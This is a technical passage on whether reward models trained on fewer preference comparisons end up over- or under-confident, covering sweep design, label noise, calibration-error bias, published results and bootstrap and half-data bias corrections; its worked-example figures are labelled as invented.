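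An older experiment seems to point the other way, but the reward it measured is a poor guide to confidence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained smaller proxy reward models on labels from a large reward model, whose scores they treated as the true, or gold, reward. Training a proxy for four passes instead of one made no difference to the gold reward they reached by optimizing against it, while one pass over four times as much data did much better. The scale of the proxy scores does not affect best-of-N sampling, and Gao and colleagues expected it to matter little in their reinforcement learning. The extra passes could therefore have changed that scale without affecting the result.

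Training with a fixed number of passes over the data shows what happens when a developer collects fewer comparisons and trains as usual. Fixing the number of updates instead comes closer to isolating the effect of the data, although repeating the smaller datasets more often adds memorization. A developer can also shrink the batches in proportion to the dataset, which keeps both passes and updates constant but makes each update noisier. A sensible design is a full sweep with the usual number of passes, plus equal-update runs at two of the smaller sizes.

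### Whether to retune the settings

Keeping the penalty and learning rate the same at every size shows how one set of training settings performs as the data grow. The developer should report whether the penalty is added to the total loss or the average loss, since this changes its effect at each size. Reusing settings is common. For example, *RewardUQ* tuned its methods on a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons and reused the settings on datasets of 77,000 and 273,000.

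Retuning hyperparameters at each training set size shows what a careful developer would get, but it can hide the effect of size on confidence. For example, a higher learning rate compensates for fewer updates, so tuning it may remove most of the under-confidence at small sizes. Log-loss on separate validation prompts is a better criterion for retuning than accuracy. Accuracy barely changes with the strength of the penalty, so choosing the penalty by accuracy adds arbitrary changes of scale to the curve.

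Fixed settings are better for the main sweep, with additional retuned runs at the smallest and largest sizes. If the trend in confidence disappears after retuning, it came from settings that suited only some of the sizes.

### Labels in simulated sweeps

Human comparisons are expensive, so many sweeps use labels from a gold reward model. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. Human preferences are noisy, so labels made this way can't be used to test whether a model is calibrated to them.

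If a pair's gold scores imply that labellers prefer A 70% of the time, the noiseless rule still labels A the winner every time. A larger training set provides more evidence that A has the higher gold reward, so the proxy's predicted probability that A wins rightly approaches 1. The proxy can therefore be perfectly calibrated on noiseless test labels and still be far too confident about what labellers would choose. The gaps in such a sweep grow with the training set only because the labels contain no noise to limit them.

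Gao and colleagues recognized that their labels were miscalibrated. After training, they rescaled each proxy's reward gaps to fit soft labels, which record the gold model's probabilities instead of its choices. Rescaling makes the proxies comparable, but it also sets the calibration slope to about 1 at every training set size, which removes the change in confidence that the test should measure.

The better fix is to sample the training labels, marking A as preferred with probability σ(gold gap). Aouad and colleagues ran their sweep with both noiseless and sampled labels, drawing each sampled label once and keeping it fixed. Of their 300,000 sampled labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones, so even the gold model would match only 66.4% of them. Gao and colleagues also tried sampling but found the results noisier, so this method needs extra runs.

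The scale of the gold scores determines how noisy the sampled labels are, so the developer has to choose it deliberately. One way is to multiply the differences between gold scores by a constant, chosen so that two labels sampled independently for the same pair agree as often as two human labellers do. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite an agreement rate of 73% from an earlier project. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, instead trained their gold model on human comparisons and sampled labels from its probabilities. With either method, the developer knows the true probability for every test pair and can compare predictions with it directly, which removes the noise of the test labels.

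The opposite mismatch arises when the training labels are noisier than the test labels. Khan and Misri replaced some training labels with wrong ones and tested on clean ones. Average confidence minus accuracy was +6.6 points with clean training labels, −4.6 with 10% of labels wrong and −24.3 with 40% wrong. Part of the shift may come from the final step in their training program, which rescales the predictions using some of the same corrupted data. Shen and colleagues found that flipping 30% of the training labels lowered a reward model's expected calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. Flipped labels pull predictions towards one half, which reduces the calibration error of a model that starts out over-confident, so the lower error does not mean that wrong labels improve a reward model.

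### Why binned calibration error misleads

Besides lacking a sign, the expected calibration error is a problem in a sweep because it is a plug-in estimate that is biased upward. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) explain in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that the observed frequency in a bin differs from the true one by chance, and that the absolute value turns differences in either direction into positive error.

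Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives probabilities near 0.7 to 1,000 test pairs, which the developer sorts into 10 bins of 100. The observed frequency in each bin has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 0.046. The average absolute value of Gaussian noise is 0.80 times its standard deviation, so the measured calibration error averages about 0.037 even though the true error is zero. With 10,000 pairs in the same 10 bins, it would still average about 0.012.

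*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) confirmed by simulation that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. It also found that bins with equal numbers of cases produce less bias than bins of equal width. The effect also appears in real data. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, reports an average error of 0.263 on random test sets of 50 items and 0.240 on test sets of 500.

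*Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) argues that comparisons between methods remain reliable, because the noise is unlikely to favour one of them. Even if the ranking is right, though, the noise distorts the size of the difference. In the example above, a model whose probabilities are all 0.03 too high would have a measured error of about 0.044, compared with 0.037 for the perfect model. A sweep that removed this over-confidence would therefore show an improvement of only 0.007, rather than 0.03.

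Kumar and colleagues prove that binning can also hide error, because over-confident and under-confident predictions in the same bin cancel out. To correct the upward bias in the squared version of the error, they subtract f(1 − f)/(m − 1) from each bin's squared difference, where f is the observed frequency and m is the number of cases in the bin.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids bins by fitting a correction to the predictions on part of the test set and measuring how much it improves them on the rest. In the paper's trials, most methods that fit and measure on the same test points overestimated the absolute error 69% to 98% of the time, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the V-ECE method. The method also measures over-confidence and under-confidence separately.

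### Signed measures and their intervals

For a sweep over training set sizes, the calibration slope and average confidence minus accuracy are better main measures than expected calibration error, because their noise can go in either direction and mostly averages out. They also show whether the model is over-confident or under-confident, which expected calibration error does not. In Khan and Misri's results, expected calibration error was 7.0% with clean labels and 6.4% with 10% of training labels wrong, although the model had gone from over-confident to under-confident.

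Average confidence minus accuracy can be zero when a model is too confident about easy pairs and not confident enough about hard ones. Plotting observed frequency against predicted probability at the smallest and largest training set sizes can reveal these errors. Shen and colleagues warn against keeping the dataset's response order in such plots. Datasets usually list the preferred response first, which would make the observed frequency 100% in every bin. Including each pair in both orders fixes this. The slope avoids the problem if the developer fits it without an intercept.

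The intervals have to allow for pairs that share a prompt, since a model that misjudges one pair is likely to misjudge others from the same prompt. The usual method is to draw whole test prompts with replacement, recompute the measure each time and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Treating the pairs as independent can make the intervals much too narrow. Aouad and colleagues had 128 test prompts with 8,192 responses each, enough for 524,288 separate pairs. If the errors on two pairs from the same prompt had a correlation of only 0.02, those pairs would be worth about 6,300 independent ones. When comparing two training set sizes, the developer should use the same draws for both models, so that differences in prompt difficulty between draws affect both equally.

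These intervals account only for the choice of test prompts, not for variation between training orders and seeds, so the plot should also show each run as a point.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A developer has 3,000 test pairs from 1,500 unseen prompts and trains with 100 comparisons per update. Each row averages six runs, two seeds for each of three random orders. The intervals account for the choice of test prompts and the variation between runs.

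| Comparisons | Passes | Updates | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | Slope (95% interval) | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 20 | 61.3% | 57.3% | −4.0 | 1.60 (1.35–1.85) | 0.658 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 40 | 63.8% | 60.6% | −3.2 | 1.35 (1.18–1.52) | 0.638 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 80 | 66.1% | 64.3% | −1.8 | 1.15 (1.02–1.28) | 0.615 |
| 16,000 | 1 | 160 | 67.5% | 67.5% | 0.0 | 1.00 (0.90–1.10) | 0.599 |
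| 32,000 | 1 | 320 | 68.9% | 70.1% | +1.2 | 0.92 (0.83–1.01) | 0.586 |
| 8,000 | 4 | 320 | 66.8% | 72.4% | +5.6 | 0.68 (0.60–0.76) | 0.620 |
| 2,000 | 16 | 320 | 62.0% | 74.5% | +12.5 | 0.40 (0.34–0.46) | 0.718 |

On average, the models in the first row scored the preferred response higher in 1,840 of the 3,000 pairs, an accuracy of 61.3%. Their average confidence was 57.3%, so they were under-confident by 4.0 points.

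Across the five one-pass rows, accuracy and log-loss improve steadily as the training set grows, so training works at every size. The slope falls from 1.60 to 0.92, and the intervals for the smallest and largest training sets are far apart, so confidence changes with training set size. The interval at 32,000 comparisons includes 1, so the developer cannot yet conclude that the model trained on that set is over-confident.

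The trend reverses in the equal-update rows, where every model gets 320 updates. The slope rises from 0.40 for 2,000 comparisons to 0.68 for 8,000 and 0.92 for 32,000. The under-confidence of the small one-pass models therefore comes from too few updates rather than too few comparisons. Sixteen passes over 2,000 comparisons give a log-loss of 0.718, which is worse than the 0.693 from predicting one half for every pair. Accuracy is still slightly higher than after one pass.

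Any conclusion has to state the training rule, because the direction of the effect depends on it. Training on fewer comparisons makes this reward model under-confident with one pass over the data, but over-confident with a fixed number of updates. After one pass on 4,000 comparisons, its gaps should be too small by a factor of about 1.35. The table gives no basis for a prediction at 500,000 comparisons.

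### Signs of a faulty sweep

Several patterns suggest a mistake in the design or the code:

- **The slope is close to 1 at every size.** The training program may be rescaling the scores before the developer measures them. Khan and Misri's program did this with a slice of each training set, which was only 14 examples at the smallest size. The sweep should use the raw scores.
- **The smallest models are near 50% accuracy.** Their scores contain almost no information, so their slopes are mostly noise. Gao and colleagues saw little improvement over chance below about 2,000 comparisons.
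- **Gaps keep growing after accuracy has levelled off.** In a simulation, this suggests noiseless labels. In a sweep with equal updates, it suggests that the larger runs had more updates than intended.
- **Accuracy is much higher on some test prompts than on others of the same kind.** Near-duplicates of those prompts may be in the training data.
- **Calibration error differs between test sets of different sizes.** The bias of the binned estimate alone can cause this.
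- **The trend depends on one order or seed.** If removing a single run changes the direction, the developer needs more runs before drawing a conclusion.

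## What experiments on language-model reward models have found

Experiments have not established whether reward models trained on fewer comparisons are over-confident or under-confident. Accuracy usually rises with the number of comparisons, and Gleave and Irving found that calibration improves as well, but it could improve whether the models were over-confident or under-confident to begin with. Hardly any study changes only the number of comparisons and reports which of the two occurs. Recent studies that vary the number tend to report other results. Aouad and colleagues, for example, went from 600 comparisons to 300,000 and reported the gold reward that optimization reached.

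Growing score gaps are a problem only if the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy. If more data raises accuracy from 62% to 70%, a calibrated model's average confidence should also rise by eight points.

### How accuracy grows with the number of comparisons

Shen and colleagues trained reward models on subsets of four public preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons each. Doubling the data helped most on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where accuracy on held-out comparisons rose by 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling, depending on the model. Models with 7 billion parameters gained less per doubling than models with 350 million or 1 billion. Shen and colleagues also cite an earlier summarization project, in which accuracy rose by 1.1% per doubling up to about 65,000 comparisons, and the reward models for Meta's Llama 2, which were still improving at 2.9 million comparisons.

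A 2022 study of conversations with a chat assistant found a similar pattern. The developers trained seven reward models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on crowdworkers' choices between two replies. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about the same amount. The developers trained each model in one pass over the data at a fixed learning rate, so a single run shows the accuracy at every dataset size up to the full set.

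More training data of one kind does not always make a reward model better at judging other kinds of data. When Shen and colleagues tested their models on RewardBench, a public benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning, larger training sets often brought no improvement and sometimes made results worse. In one case, training on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from a dataset of general assistant conversations.

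A reward model can also rank responses well without learning how strongly people prefer them. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) measured both abilities over 100 runs of simulations with known utilities. They defined strength of preference as the absolute difference between two items' utilities, and correlated the true differences with the predicted ones. Their own method, which also learns from signals such as how quickly people choose, matched the standard Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. But a model whose predicted differences are all twice the true ones would still get a perfect correlation of 1, so this measure cannot detect over-confidence.

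### A possible minimum of about 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied both the dataset size and the reward model size, using models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 simulated comparisons and kept 10,000 for testing. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, the test loss stayed close to chance at every model size. With more data than that, all the models improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

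A reward model can have a loss near chance (0.693) because it gives all responses nearly the same score, or because it ranks pairs fairly well but with too much confidence. For example, a model that ranks 60% of pairs correctly and is always 70% confident has a loss of 0.696, slightly above chance.

Other results from Gao and colleagues support the first explanation. Optimizing against the models trained on the smallest datasets brought little gold reward, even with best-of-N sampling, which depends only on ranking, so these models could barely rank responses. A model that ranked pairs at chance with 70% confidence would have a loss of 0.780, so these models' scores must have been close together.

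A model that is right half the time should be 50% confident, so this is not under-confidence. These models may have been well calibrated only because they had learned almost nothing.

The threshold of 2,000 comparisons may not apply in other settings. Larger models did not pass it much earlier than small ones, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result contradicts some of their other findings and may be an artifact of their set-up. Their labels also contained no noise, so a model trained on human labels might need more comparisons before it learns anything useful.

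### Calibration in summaries and conversations

The most direct evidence on calibration and dataset size comes from Gleave and Irving. They trained reward models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, using both the full training set of 92,858 comparisons and smaller amounts of data. To check calibration, they sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence and plotted the share of correct predictions in each bin. They found that the models were well calibrated overall, and that calibration improved with more data or more parameters.

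Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this trend. The main test set had 50,719 comparisons, or about 5,000 per bin if the predictions were evenly spread, so chance would move the accuracy in a bin by less than one percentage point. The plots for a second test set, of 2,284 comparisons between news summaries, are less reliable because, with about 230 comparisons per bin, chance would move the accuracy by about three points.

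Gleave and Irving describe the trend as an improvement but don't report a calibration slope or any other signed measure. The trend could equally mean that over-confidence fades as the number of parameters per comparison falls, or that models with little data are under-confident because they train for too few steps. For their accuracy figures, Gleave and Irving used the saved version of each model that did best on validation comparisons. If they chose the models in the calibration plots in the same way, the number of passes over the data may also have varied between dataset sizes.

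The developers of the 2022 chat assistant also checked calibration, but in finished reward models. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident. The mixture had about 91,000 comparisons and the helpfulness set had about 62,000, so a single pass through the mixture also gave the model more updates. A shortage of data or training therefore cannot explain why the mixed model was less confident. Conflict between the two kinds of label is a likelier cause, since the most helpful reply to a harmful request is often the wrong one to prefer when judging harmlessness.

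These models also made a few very confident mistakes on examples written by people, scoring polished but subtly wrong answers above admissions of ignorance. Their training data contained only machine-written replies, so their good calibration on familiar responses did not extend to these human-written examples.

### RewardUQ's comparison of methods

*RewardUQ* compares calibration across four kinds of reward model, each of which gives a score and an estimate of its uncertainty:

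- an ensemble of 20 small networks that share one frozen language model;
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a language model's layers;
- a chatbot trained by direct preference optimization, whose implied reward is averaged over 20 random patterns of switched-off units;
- a single linear layer on a frozen language model, with a Bayesian estimate of the uncertainty in its weights.

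The researchers trained these on about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, 77,000 from Skywork and 273,000 from the data for the Tulu 3 chatbot, making one pass over each dataset. Expected calibration error on RewardBench was mostly below 0.10.

These results cannot isolate the effect of dataset size, because the three datasets come from different sources and the length of training also varied. All methods except the LoRA ensemble used 64 comparisons per update, which gives them about 970 updates for 62,000 comparisons and about 4,300 for 273,000.

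The low calibration errors may also partly reflect how the settings were chosen. The researchers tuned the settings on UltraFeedback and rejected any with a calibration error above 0.05 there. A developer who chooses settings by accuracy alone might get much worse calibration from the same methods.

*RewardUQ* reports that the predictions of smaller models cluster around one half, but that these models are slightly over-confident when they make a confident prediction. These findings are compatible because a model with little information should mostly make predictions near one half, and its few confident predictions can still be right less often than predicted.

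The paper also attributes a levelling-off in its ranking score to greater over-confidence in larger models, but the evidence is indirect. A prediction counts as confident when the uncertainty intervals of the two responses do not overlap, and confident mistakes lower the score. In the paper's supplementary results, confident mistakes became less common as models grew, but more slowly than confident correct predictions became more common, which could happen without calibration getting worse.

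*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) evaluates the Bradley-Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, and reports results for the ten best calibrated. These results are a useful check on finished models, but the models differ in training data, base model and settings. Reporting only the ten best also leaves out the poorly calibrated models, which a study of dataset size would need to include.

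### Pairs the model has already seen

How much a training comparison changes a reward model's confidence depends on whether the model is later tested on that same pair. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measured this by training the same 1-billion-parameter model 25 times on random subsets of a dataset. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the models and held out from the other five. The difference between the two groups' average probabilities for the preferred response shows how much training on that pair raised the probability.

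They did this for two datasets, PRISM with 57,900 pairs and Community with 137,000, and split the data by user so that the model could not use a person's other choices to predict the held-out ones. The model gave most pairs a higher probability when it had trained on them. The gain was greatest for easy pairs, where users strongly preferred one response. For pairs in the training data, the probability rose steadily with the strength of the user's preference, but for held-out PRISM pairs it hardly changed except at the extremes.

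This fits the theory that training can keep widening the gap on a pair with a single label. In PRISM, the training objective also included the strength of each preference, which would directly widen the gaps on easy pairs. But preference strength was also a dominant predictor of confidence on training pairs in Community, where the model never received it.

Score gaps measured on the training set would therefore overstate the model's confidence on new pairs. Large training-set gaps do not by themselves make the model over-confident on new data. If its scores cannot separate easy new pairs from hard ones, moderate probabilities are correct for those pairs.

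Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes over the data, but validation loss and accuracy were both best after the first. The drop in accuracy means that the extra passes made the ranking worse, whatever they did to the scale of the scores. The study does not show how this effect depends on the number of comparisons, because every subset contained about 80% of its dataset.

### Millions of comparisons

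At the other extreme, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The answer with more net votes counted as preferred. Each model made a single pass through the data, with 10,000 pairs per update, so even the full dataset gave only about 1,500 updates.

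Wang and colleagues tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets from other sources. The outcome depended on the kind of test:

- When one response contained a deliberate flaw, such as a factual error, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- When one response was objectively correct, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on every test. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest improved on none.
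- When the labels recorded the subjective preferences of people or of GPT-4, the loss soon stopped falling and sometimes rose.

A model's loss can rise because it becomes over-confident or because it ranks pairs less accurately. For example, if a model continues to rank 65% of pairs correctly but its confidence on every pair rises from 65% to 80%, its loss rises from 0.647 to 0.708. Wang and colleagues suspect a different cause, a conflict between what StackExchange voters reward and what the test labellers prefer. Their models became less inclined to favour long answers as training went on, while some of the test labellers still favoured them.

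One of their checks comes very close to measuring confidence. To separate style from content, they multiplied each score gap by a fitted factor and added terms for length and formatting. For comparison, they also fitted the factor without the style terms, and that factor is the calibration slope on that test set. They note that this fit lowered the losses, so the original scale was not the best for these labels. The main text reports the losses but not the fitted factors, which would have shown whether the scores were too spread out or too compressed.

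Wang and colleagues also found that the models' choices correlated more strongly with length than human choices did, and they conclude that the models relied too much on style. The stronger correlation isn't evidence of over-confidence, because a perfectly calibrated model would show the same pattern. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the time and length is all the model has learned. A calibrated model would give every longer answer a probability of 0.6, so it would pick the longer answer every time, while humans pick it only 60% of the time.

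Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on three smaller datasets, with about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. When they started from an ordinary 7-billion-parameter language model, accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena was 63.3%, 63.2% and 66.2%, respectively. Accuracy rose about three points with more than a hundred times as much data, although the datasets again differ in source. They trained for at least two passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. Selecting by validation loss tends to exclude badly over-confident versions, so it would have hidden part of any effect of dataset size on calibration.

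Even a very large training set does not guarantee calibration. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models in *RewardUQ* had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs, yet one of them gave probabilities that fitted LMArena votes worse than a constant prediction of one half. More comparisons of the same kind would probably not fix an error this large. A mismatch between the training labels and the votes is a more plausible cause than a shortage of data.

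### Which conditions explain the differences

The table sets the predictions of theory beside the closest evidence from language-model reward models. None of these experiments isolates its condition completely.

| Condition | Predicted push | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few updates in a single pass | Under-confident | Gao and colleagues found near-chance loss on the smallest datasets, but reported no slopes |
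| Repeated passes | Over-confident | Verhoeven and colleagues found the best validation loss after one pass of three |
| More parameters per comparison | Over-confident | Gleave and Irving found better calibration in larger models |
| Noisier training labels | Less confident | Shen and colleagues saw predictions move towards one half |
| Noisier labels in use than in training | Over-confident | Possible explanation for the Skywork model's errors on LMArena votes |

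The result for parameters contradicts the theory only if every parameter counts equally, which is unlikely in a pretrained network. The largest model in Gleave and Irving's experiments was well calibrated even though fine-tuning changed all of its parameters, about 14,500 for each comparison in the full training set.

Gleave and Irving and *RewardUQ* also seem to disagree about whether larger models are better calibrated. Their test data may explain part of the difference. Gleave and Irving tested mainly on new summaries from the same source as the training data, while *RewardUQ* used a benchmark built from other sources. Both designs test whether the model has learned how often labellers disagree, but the benchmark also tests whether that rate is the same elsewhere. On a benchmark where one response is clearly correct, the preferred response should win more often than in everyday human votes,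 which would make the same scores look less over-confident.

Label noise can change confidence even when the number of comparisons stays the same. Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on equal amounts of data from different datasets, and the models trained on some datasets made more confident predictions. Flipping enough labels at random made the datasets indistinguishable. As more labels were flipped, predicted probabilities moved towards one half fastest for a dataset of assistant conversations and a dataset of votes from Chatbot Arena. Shen and colleagues suggest that the assistant conversations may have had noisier labels to begin with.

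Training choices matter as well. Shen and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback with unflipped labels and found a calibration error of 0.183. *RewardUQ* used the same source and mostly found errors below 0.10, after rejecting settings with poor calibration. The two projects also used different models and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning. Even so, the difference between their results is large enough to hide a moderate effect of dataset size.

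The way a penalty enters the loss could also hide that effect. *RewardUQ*'s linear model adds its weight penalty to the average loss, so the penalty would still shrink the weights on a larger dataset unless the developer retuned the penalty.

When two reward models trained on different amounts of data differ in confidence, a developer should check the number of updates, the penalty and the noise in the labels before attributing the difference to the amount of data. The results on summaries and helpfulness show that a model trained for one pass over tens of thousands of comparisons can be well calibrated on similar data. Whether it would be overconfident or underconfident with fewer comparisons still has to be measured.

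## Estimating the bias from one dataset by bootstrap and subsampling

To measure the bias of a fitted gap directly, a developer would have to collect many new sets of comparisons and train a reward model on each. Resampling approximates this with one dataset by retraining on altered versions of it and inferring the bias from how the gaps change. This works well for models with few parameters and plenty of data, but for large models the estimate can be much too high or much too low.

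### The bootstrap estimate

The bootstrap treats the dataset as if it were the whole population of comparisons. The steps are:

1. Train a reward model on all n comparisons and record its gap on each held-out pair.
2. Draw n comparisons from the dataset at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Train a new model on this sample with the same settings, and record its gaps on the same held-out pairs.
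4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and average the refitted gaps.

The estimates are then

estimated bias = average of refits − original fit

corrected gap = 2 × original fit − average of refits

In this artificial population, the correct gap is the one fitted to the full dataset, so the developer knows it. The method assumes that the original fit differs from the true gap by as much, on average, as the refits differ from the original.

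Suppose A wins 28 of its 40 comparisons with B, so the fitted gap is ln(28/12), or 0.847. The refits behave like fits to 40 comparisons with a true p of 0.7, so by the earlier formula for the bias of the log-odds they average about 0.871. The estimated bias is 0.024 and the corrected gap is 0.823. If the true p is 0.7, the correction makes this estimate worse, because the uncorrected gap already equals the true one. Over many such datasets, however, the uncorrected gap averages about 0.871, and the correction brings that average back to about 0.847.

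For a single pair, the refitted gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.345, so the average of 20 refits has a standard error of 0.077, three times the bias. Reducing the standard error to half the bias would take about 830 refits.

Pooling many pairs reduces that number. The developer can plot the average refitted gap against the original gap for every held-out pair and fit a line through the origin. A slope of 1.03 means that refitting inflates the gaps by 3%, which is the estimate of how much the original fit inflated them. Averaging the gaps would not work, because swapping two responses reverses the sign. The pairs should come from outside the training set because each resample contains a different selection of the training pairs, and Verhoeven and colleagues found that training on a pair raises the model's confidence in it.

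Resampling estimates only the part of the bias that depends on the number of comparisons, because every resample contains the labellers' shared preferences, such as a liking for long answers.

### Half-data extrapolation

Subsampling means training on smaller sets drawn without replacement. Suppose the bias is c/n for some constant c. Training on half the data then doubles it:

average full fit = true gap + c/n

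average half-data fit = true gap + 2c/n

The full fit minus the average half-data fit is therefore −c/n on average. Adding this to the full fit gives

corrected gap = 2 × full fit − average half-data fit

and the bias of order 1/n is gone. For p = 0.7, the average gap is 0.871 with 40 comparisons and 0.895 with 20, to leading order. Twice 0.871 minus 0.895 is 0.847, the true gap. The exact averages, leaving out the rare sets in which one response wins every time, are 0.873 and 0.902, which give 0.844. The slight over-correction comes from the next term in the bias, since a term d/n² in the full fit becomes −2d/n² in the corrected one.

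Other fractions also work. If each subset contains a fraction r of the data, the developer multiplies the difference between the full fit and the subset average by r/(1 − r) before adding it to the full fit. The multiplier is 1 at r = 0.5, 9 at r = 0.9, and n − 1 in the classical jackknife, which leaves out one comparison at a time. Reward models trained on the same data with different seeds differ, and a large multiplier magnifies that variation along with the bias, so half the data is a sensible default.

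Training on both halves of each random split also helps. A correction based on only one half is so noisy that it doubles the variance of the result. Most of the noise from the split cancels when both halves are used, because whatever is unusual about one half is missing from the other.

A developer can check the assumption that the bias is c/n by also training on quarters of the data. The biases at a quarter, a half and all of the data should be 4c/n, 2c/n and c/n, so moving from a quarter to a half should change the gaps twice as much as moving from a half to the whole. If it does not, the extrapolation is unreliable.

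Single-pass training can easily break the assumption, because a model trained on half the data then gets half the updates. In the earlier example of early stopping, where A wins 70% of comparisons, the gap is 0.76 at t = 10 and would be 0.58 at t = 5. Extrapolating gives 0.94, well above the true 0.847. Training the half-data models for as many updates as the full model removes this effect, but the correction then covers only the bias from having few comparisons and leaves the bias from stopping early.

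### What each scheme changes in the data

A bootstrap sample from n comparisons leaves out any given one with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is close to 1/e, or 37%, for large n. A sample from 10,000 comparisons therefore contains about 6,320 distinct ones. About 3,680 of these appear once, 1,840 twice and 800 three or more times.

The bootstrap also amounts to putting random weights on the original comparisons, where each weight is the number of times a comparison appears. The weights have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) points out that this gives an effective sample size of about n/2. The effective size is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares, here n²/(2n). It is smaller than the number of distinct comparisons in a resample, about 63% of n, because the weights on those comparisons are uneven.

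A simpler scheme gives each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal chance. These weights also average 1 and have a variance of 1. To first order, a fitted gap is an average of contributions from the individual comparisons. If those contributions have variance σ², reweighting moves the average by

(1/n) × sum of (weight − 1) × (contribution − average contribution)

and this shift has variance σ²/n. The refits therefore scatter around the full fit as much as fits to fresh sets of n comparisons would scatter around their own average. But every retained comparison has the same weight, so without a penalty each refit is the same as training on about n/2 comparisons, and it has the bias of a dataset that size. With 40 comparisons at p = 0.7, the refits scatter by about 0.345, as for 40, but average about 0.895, as for 20.

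This is why the bootstrap and half-data formulas are identical. *Observations on Bagging* shows that, in general, drawing a fraction r of the data without replacement matches drawing a fraction r/(1 − r) with replacement, so half-samples correspond to the standard bootstrap.

The schemes differ once training includes a penalty or a fixed number of passes:

| Scheme | Distinct comparisons | Total weight | Updates in one pass | Effect of a penalty added to the total loss |
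|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 63% | n | As in the full fit | Same as in the full fit |
| Weights of 0 or 2 | About 50% | About n | As in the full fit, if zero-weight comparisons stay in the batches | Same as in the full fit |
| Half the data, weight 1 | 50% | n/2 | Half as many | Twice as strong relative to the data |

In the single-pair example with penalty (c/2)z², c = 1 and A winning 70% of the time, the fitted gap is 0.76 with 40 comparisons and 0.69 with 20, ignoring sampling noise. Half-data extrapolation gives 0.83, close to the unpenalized 0.85. Bootstrap refits keep the total weight at 40, so the penalty shrinks them as much as it shrank the original fit. Their average is also about 0.76, so the bootstrap estimate of the bias is near zero even though the true bias is not.

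In *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression*, Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues (2024) find the same fault in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. With ten times as many observations per parameter, the true squared bias falls by a factor of 100, but the bootstrap estimate falls by a factor of 10,000. Subsampling estimates fall at the right rate, though the bootstrap is better at estimating the spread. Neither method detects the shrinkage caused by adding a penalty of fixed strength to the average loss, because that shrinkage is the same at every dataset size.

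Resampling small or nearly unanimous data can also remove every win for one option, which makes the best-fitting gap infinite. If A wins nine of ten comparisons, B's only win is missing from 35% of bootstrap samples and 50% of half-samples. *Applications of the Fractional-Random-Weight Bootstrap* (2018) proposes random fractional weights for cases where whole-number resampling works poorly. If every weight is positive, every comparison stays in the data, so a refit has a finite solution whenever the original fit has one.

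*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) finds that weights of 0 and 2 give the most stable variance estimates, though their advantage over bootstrap counts is small. But these weights are symmetric around 1, and Babu's *Subsample and Half-Sample Methods* shows that half-samples miss the skewness of an estimate, which the bootstrap captures for a simple average. This matters more for lopsided confidence intervals than for an estimate of average bias.

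### Resampling whole prompts

If a dataset has several comparisons per prompt, the developer should draw or drop whole prompts. Suppose each prompt has ten comparisons, and the contributions of two comparisons from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the fitted gap is then 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, times what it would be with independent comparisons. Resampling individual comparisons ignores this correlation and gives little more than half the true variance. It therefore also underestimates the bias, whose leading term is half the curvature times the variance.

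*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* warns that naive resampling can greatly underestimate the variance in large datasets whose observations share factors. Labellers can be such a factor, since one person usually judges many prompts. A developer can account for shared prompts and labellers by drawing one random weight per prompt and one per labeller, then weighting each comparison by the product of the two.

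For half-data extrapolation, the developer should also split by prompt, as in a size sweep, so the result shows the effect of having fewer prompts.

### Many parameters relative to the data

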